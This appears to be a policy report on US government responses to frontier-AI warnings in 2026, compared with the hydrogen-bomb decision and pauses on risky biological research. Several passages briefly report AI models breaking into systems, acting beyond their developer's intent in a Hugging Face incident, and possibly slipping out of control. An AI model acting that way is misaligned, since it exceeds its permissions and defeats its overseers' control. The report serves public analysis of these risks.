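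The third act of the day was an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Basu adds that Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law. The change could confuse an important debate, because insiders use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which Sanders and Casar want to ban. If the word comes to mean AI in general, their bill will sound like a ban on chatbots, and a warning about superintelligence will sound like a complaint about all AI.

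### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre added the new term to its name and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the only civilian body in Washington whose main job is to test frontier models, so its condition is a good indication of how seriously the government takes testing.

The centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported this a week before the petition appeared. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre had 20 to 30 full-time employees in April, so the move would take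 at least a tenth of its staff.

By November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research.

The centre was never fully independent, because the commerce secretary answers to the president. The new arrangement even has an advantage, since a tester who finds a dangerous model can now tell people with the power to act. The end of publication is a more serious loss, because Congress and outside scientists could compare the centre's published research with what the companies and the president said. If its results go only to the White House, a president who has called the danger a hoax can decide whether anyone else hears about a bad result.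 Informal reporting makes this worse, because it may leave few records for a congressional committee to request.

### The election and the new Congress

Voters elected a new Congress on 3 November, and its term begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that the old Congress has not passed by then expire and have to be reintroduced. That left the lame-duck weeks Cruz had mentioned. Members often attach unrelated measures to the annual defence bill at that time of year, because Congress passes one every year. Republicans had tried to pass pre-emption this way in 2025 and failed.

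Trump can still veto a safety law that the new members support, but the House can take some steps without him. Before the election, Democrats discussed a select committee on AI, which could hold hearings, demand documents and employ staff who understand the technology. It could ask CAISI's testers what they had found and OpenAI's executives why they had dismissed their employees' warnings. These are modest steps, but they would give officials information that they now get mainly from the companies. The House's new AI safety caucus has none of these powers, but members of both parties can use it to prepare bills.

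### What three states require

State laws impose the strictest safety duties on frontier developers in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

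Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and resemble the third layer of Trump's accord, except that companies cannot decline them. None of the three state laws limits how fast a company may train more capable models, and all three came before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. A federal override would suspend all three.

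### The record in one table

The table lists the main federal acts between June and November 2026 that responded to dangers from frontier AI or to China's pursuit of it.

| Date | Act | Likely trigger | Binding on companies? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Mythos's hacking ability | No | Invites companies to let the government test models before release |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Fear that users could get around guardrails | Yes | Kept two models off the market for several weeks |
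| Early August | Review framework | The June order's deadline | No | Sets the terms of the tests |
| September | US–China alert system | Fear of serious AI incidents | No | Lets the two governments warn each other |
| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | Break-ins by models, insiders' warnings, the coming election | No | Promises internal controls and outside audits |
| 16 November | Tighter export rules for chips | Chinese companies' access to computing power | Yes | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips |
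| 19 November | US–China "minimum guardrails" | Military use of AI | No | Keeps humans involved in some military decisions |

Five of the seven were security or testing measures, if the accord's audits count as testing and the export controls on Anthropic as protection against misuse. Two of the seven were binding on companies, and none limited the training of an American model. The strictest measure the government took was a limit on release, in June.

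Both binding acts relied on export law, which officials could already use without asking Congress or admitting that American AI might be dangerous to Americans. Export law is of little use against a loss of control, because a model could be out of control inside an American data centre without having been exported.

The agreements with China were the government's only steps towards the international cooperation the July petitioners wanted, and Trump was ambivalent about them. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported his refusal within days of the summit that produced the alert system. Neither agreement provides a way to measure or slow the automation of AI research.

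Washington therefore did less than the insiders had asked for. Pachocki wanted common standards that would become compulsory, but got a promise that companies would meet to discuss them. Amodei wanted the government to support limits on the rate of progress, but no federal act mentions any. The gap is much smaller for outside evaluation, which the companies accepted in principle and could carry out properly if they chose to.

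### Whether the acts followed the warnings

An act that comes after a warning may have had another cause. Trump signed the accord exactly three weeks after Coxon resigned, but the timing alone is very weak evidence that the resignation led to the accord. If the seven acts had fallen at random over the six months, any given three weeks would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one.

Most of the other acts had different causes. The June order and the export controls came before the main warnings of 2026, and the August framework followed a deadline set in June. The chip rules were about China and came during a scandal over Nvidia.

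The accord is the action that the warnings most likely helped to cause. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and two weeks later he signed the accord, which calls for four layers of guardrails. The warnings had filled the news during those two weeks. Neither the election, which had been on the calendar all year, nor the first break-ins, which had been public since July, explains very well why he changed course in late September. The accord also covers alignment and training, which insiders had stressed and the June order had left out.

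The election may still explain the accord's form. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Voters in many places were also angry about data centres, and Trump promised at the same appearance that the companies would make "massive contributions" to communities near the centres. A voluntary pact let him respond to the public's worry without burdening an industry that supports him. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee.

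Drafts and emails could partly settle what caused the accord. If White House staff began writing it before 8 September, the break-ins or the election were the main cause. If they began in the week after Amodei's essay, there is a strong case that the insiders caused it.

### Hacking ability and warnings of extinction

Officials did more about Mythos than about any prediction of human extinction. Mythos's skill at hacking led to an executive order, a classified testing programme and a role for the NSA. Concern about misuse of Fable 5 led to the only binding limit on a release. The president responded to predictions of extinction by calling the danger a hoax, and then signed an unenforceable pact.

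One reason is that hacking ability is easy to demonstrate. An engineer can show an official a flaw that a model has found in software the government uses, and another engineer can confirm it the same day. The official is then almost certain of the danger, and requesting 30 days' access is such a small step that the decision is easy. Nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance, so an official has to rely on the judgement of whoever predicts it.

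But the two dangers differ in other ways too. Hacking is usually the work of hostile people, and Washington has agencies to deal with them. The response to hacking also suited officials who worry about China, since a model that finds flaws in American software could find them in Chinese software. Any of these reasons might have been enough to prompt the response without the demonstration.

The Hugging Face break-in helps to test whether proof was all that officials needed, because it showed models acting in ways their developer had not intended. If proof were enough, the break-in should have led to something like the response to Mythos. Instead, it led to talk of further controls in July and, after the September warnings, to one clause in a voluntary accord. The comparison is imperfect because the damage was small. Still, it suggests that a demonstration can persuade officials to acknowledge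 a danger in writing, but that they are much slower to bind a company when the danger comes from the company's own model rather than from people who might misuse it.

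## Earlier warnings by insiders: the hydrogen bomb and risky biological research

Several times before 2026, scientists working in a dangerous field asked the US government to hold back. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, against the advice of the government's scientific advisers. In 2014 President Barack Obama's administration stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and in 2025 Trump, who was trying to speed up AI, restricted such experiments again. Foreign rivalry, party politics and money mattered to different degrees in each decision, so comparing the decisions gives some idea of which pressures can stop the government from acting on a warning.

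### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb sets off a far more powerful fusion reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made America's nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and several other members had also helped build the atomic bomb.

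The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied on 30 October that no member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding one. If it worked, engineers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A bomb that could destroy hundreds of square miles would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and suggested that the country might need to produce more nuclear material.

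Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought this could work without inspectors, because instruments would probably detect another country's test from a distance.

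### The reply about the Soviet Union

Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee, according to *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum that the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman on 9 November. One of them, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that if the United States renounced the weapon and then resumed work at a tense moment, the Soviets might take it as a sign of hostile intent, which is a reason to doubt Smyth's argument. Strauss also expected that if the United States alone gave up the bomb, only the Soviet Union would have it.

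Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, made the fullest case for the hydrogen bomb. He accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he argued, they had no reason to single it out, and if it was far more destructive, its military value had to be decisive. By his figures, an attacker would need about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one very large Super could. He told Truman that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

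The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. A weapon can be much more destructive than existing ones and still add little to deterrence if the existing ones can already destroy whatever the enemy most wants to protect. McMahon put Moscow's area at about 120 square miles. Fewer than 20 atomic bombs could cover that area by his own ratio, and the United States had well over 100. His argument about forecasts was stronger. The six members had doubted that the Soviets were certain to have a Super within ten years, and McMahon pointed out that American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years.

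The military took McMahon's side. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if America did not. Truman was already inclined to agree. He wrote in his memoirs that without an international agreement on atomic energy, America "had to be ahead of any possible competitors" (quoted in *fission or fusion the decision that changed the world*, 2019).

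On 31 January 1950 Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. The officials who advised him had asked whether a feasibility study would prejudge the larger decisions, according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. It largely did, because the scientists had warned that the only way to prove the bomb feasible was to build and explode one. William Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had also ordered work at the same time on the means of delivering the bomb. Truman told officials to release nothing more about the subject without his approval, which made it hard for the scientists who had lost the argument to continue it in public.

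### The Fuchs case

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum lists him among the attendees of a 1946 conference there on the Super. He confessed to British investigators in late January 1950, and the police arrested him on 2 February, two days after Truman's order. Truman appears to have learned of the confession only after he had decided, so it probably does not explain the order.

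The Fuchs case helped turn the order into a crash programme. The Pentagon asked for all-out development later in February, and on 10 March Truman made the work a matter of the highest urgency. The case added little to the argument about what the Soviets knew, because the commissioners had told Truman in November that the Soviets were familiar with the idea and could probably build the bomb as quickly as America could. But it made that prospect seem more real, and it made scientists with left-wing pasts look like a security problem.

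### Whether the advisers were right

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one similar in design to the American device. McMahon was right to warn about Soviet speed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or as weakness.

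Herbert York, who had directed America's second weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged the advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He and Sakharov can both be right, because the six members argued that America could safely let the Soviets go first, not that restraint would stop them. They thought America's atomic bombs would still deter an attack. Nobody can now test whether they would have, since that depends on how Stalin and his successors would have behaved with a weapon that America lacked.

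### What happened to Oppenheimer

In 1954, under President Dwight Eisenhower, the commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Its lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 report against him. In an exchange quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb read out the line that a super bomb "should never be produced" and asked whether the report opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program." In June the commission, which Strauss now chaired, voted four to one against restoring his clearance.

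The majority said they relied on Oppenheimer's character and his past associations with Communists, not on his advice about the bomb. Those associations were real, and he had lied to security officers about an approach to a friend. But the government had known most of this for years and had still sought his advice. McMillan (2018), in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, blames a campaign by Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the Super, and points out that nobody had accused Oppenheimer of betraying a secret. The energy secretary cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

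Oppenheimer had given his advice in confidence, through the proper channel, to officials who had asked for it. A scientist watching the hearing could reasonably conclude that opposing a weapon was dangerous even when done this way. The hearing may have led some scientists to keep quiet later, but it can't explain why Truman rejected the advice, since he had done so four years earlier.

### A halt that scientists imposed on themselves

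In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. No law required researchers in the field to stop, but as far as anyone knows they all did. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment.

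The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The agency did not propose a full replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

The halt was easy to keep because it lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Researchers competed for discoveries, but Western governments did not see the research as a race for power. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new methods, and the scientists at Asilomar had no way of detecting it.

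### The accidents and the pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn what might arise in nature. After two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work during 2012 and 2013. In the summer of 2014, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax and bird flu.

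On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement by 18 scientists and other experts. They wrote that American laboratories were having incidents with regulated pathogens more than twice a week on average. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that could create a pandemic virus until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer methods. They suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar conference. Most signatories specialised in infectious disease, but many did not do such experiments themselves and a few were lawyers or campaigners, so they had less to lose from a halt than an AI researcher who calls for one.

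Three months later the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading through the air. Officials encouraged other researchers to stop voluntarily and expected a permanent policy within a year. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) attributes the decision to the laboratory incidents. None of those incidents had involved a deliberately enhanced virus, so officials acted on evidence that laboratories were careless, without proof that these experiments had caused harm.

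The pause affected few grants. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that the main funding institute, which had issued 1,008 grants the year before, sent letters about the pause to at least 14 institutions with 18 grants or contracts between them. The paper also mentions the risk that researchers would move the work to countries with fewer restrictions, but this never became the main argument. Supporters of the experiments talked instead about the threat from nature. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, said "Nature is the ultimate bioterrorist" in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

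The pause lasted more than three years, but officials exempted ten of the 21 projects it had stopped, according to Francis Collins, the head of NIH. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017 and introduced a health department review of risky proposals. Obama's officials had issued the guidance for this review in January 2017, and Trump's finished setting it up. Up to then, neither party had made the subject a party cause.

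*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the new review panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Scientists had won a pause, but the permanent system that followed depended mostly on the judgement of the agencies that funded the work, because they decided which proposals to send to the panel.

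### Trump's order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, just over three months after he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until new rules were ready. Institutions that broke the terms could lose federal research money for up to five years.

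Trump blamed the Biden administration for lax oversight, but that administration had written stricter rules of its own. The rules were due to take effect the day after Trump signed his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

Officials were slow to carry out the order, missing the September 2025 deadline for a new policy by almost 11 months. NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025, but Britschgi reports that many involved bacteria or fungi that posed little danger to the public and hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had signed the 2014 statement, accused the agency's virology officials of not reporting their riskiest projects. Edward Hammond, another signatory, advised NIH on the restrictions until the White House had him dismissed that August.

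The final rules appeared on 28 July 2026, the day AI employees published their petition. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls them the first explicit prohibition on this kind of research. The rules bar federal funding for experiments that could produce any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist vaccines, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review borderline projects.

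The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought it could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

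### Why restraint in biology and speed in AI

COVID-19 is the most obvious reason. Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, have both said that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* says Trump used that theory to justify the order. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. Officials who believe the theory are trying to prevent a repeat of a pandemic that has killed millions of people, whereas AI insiders are asking them to prevent a kind of harm that has never happened.

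The theory also suited the Republican Party because it blamed China, the Biden administration and scientific officials such as Anthony Fauci, whom many Republicans already distrusted. Ebright had been making much the same argument since at least 2014, under presidents of both parties. By 2025 the politicians most willing to hear it were in power, which suggests that party loyalty can help a warning as well as block one.

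Few companies stood to lose much from limits on this research, because the federal government pays for most of it. Virologists also have no super PAC. The resistance that Britschgi describes came mainly from agency officials, who could delay a policy or define it narrowly but could not threaten a politician's re-election.

China's role in policy on biological research was almost the opposite of its role in AI policy. Officials oppose limits on AI because they expect China to gain from American restraint. In biology, the United States had been paying for some of the research in China that officials considered dangerous, so restraint meant withdrawing money from a rival. This explains the order's provisions on foreign research better than those on domestic research. A ban on American experiments could in principle let Chinese virologists get ahead, and Trump accepted that risk, although he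 also promised to keep America's "global leadership" in biotechnology.

All four explanations fit the order, so the order alone can't show which mattered most. The July 2026 rules allow a slightly better comparison, because they treat biology and AI differently in the same document. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans funding for laboratory work that makes a germ more dangerous. It exempts "purely computational" research, even if scientists use software to design a new germ, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. For AI in biology, the White House science office, which also helps to set AI policy, will only convene a group to monitor progress.

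The party in power, the president and the feared catastrophe are the same on both sides of that line, so none of them explains it. The administration's enthusiasm for AI might explain it, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses the policy alongside the administration's programme to speed up science with AI. The exemption also has a reasonable justification, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. In June, Altman and Amodei had signed a letter asking lawmakers to safeguard that step by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records.

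### The cases side by side

| Case | Rivalry | Party alignment | Money at stake | Who could enforce a halt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Intense, with the Soviet Union | Weak | $200–300 million of public money, by McMahon's estimate | The president | Truman went ahead |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little that scientists knew of | None | Very little | Scientists, with help from funders | Seven-month halt, then safety rules |
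| Enhanced viruses, 2014–17 | Little | Weak | About 20 federal projects | Federal funders | Three-year pause with exemptions, then reviews |
| Enhanced viruses, 2025–26 | China seen as a source of danger | Strong, with Republicans favouring restraint | Mostly public grants | Federal funders | Suspension, then a funding ban |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Intense, with China | Partial, with Democrats more alarmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly private | Probably only Congress, through a new law | Tests and voluntary promises, no limit on training |

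The hydrogen bomb is the only earlier case that involved an intense rivalry, and the only one in which the government refused to stop. That fits the idea that rivalry keeps governments from halting dangerous work, but one refusal is very little evidence, and the bomb, unlike the biological research, was a weapon. Rivalry does not always prevent restraint, since Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War. He could do so partly because America's nuclear weapons made biological ones seem unnecessary. Government advisers had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

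These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating how often warnings succeed. Truman rejected the advice without an industry campaign like the one over AI, so a government can refuse to stop even when lobbying is weak. The 2014 pause came before either party had adopted the cause, so a halt does not require a party's support. Trump's order shows that an administration can dislike regulation in one field and impose it in another.

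These two cases are also a biased sample. People remember the warnings about the hydrogen bomb because the decision was so important, and those about gain-of-function research because of COVID-19. Warnings that officials quietly followed, or that turned out to be false alarms, are much harder to find.

### Where AI differs

In every earlier case, the government paid for most of the work. Truman's government owned the bomb programme, and biologists needed grants, so officials could stop a project by withholding money. AI companies pay for their own training runs and will continue unless somebody makes them stop. The biology policy has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It acknowledges that ending all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would take a new law.

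A halt to AI training would also be harder to verify than a ban on hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi could rely on instruments to detect a test thousands of miles away, although McMahon doubted that they would reveal much short of a full explosion. A secret training run produces no signal that can be detected from such a distance. The advisers of 1949 also knew of no peaceful use for the Super, so abandoning it would not have deprived the public of new medicines or other products. People who want to halt AI training are asking the public to give up much more.

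The danger from AI is more like that of an engineered virus than a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb harms people when a government uses it, and a country can hope to deter its enemies by owning one. An escaped virus can kill its makers and their neighbours first, and a country cannot deter an accidental escape by owning another virus. If the AI insiders are right about loss of control, an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it in much the same way. McMahon's argument for building the hydrogen bomb first assumed that America would control it. American officials who repeat his argument about AI have to assume the same about the models, and the insiders dispute that assumption.
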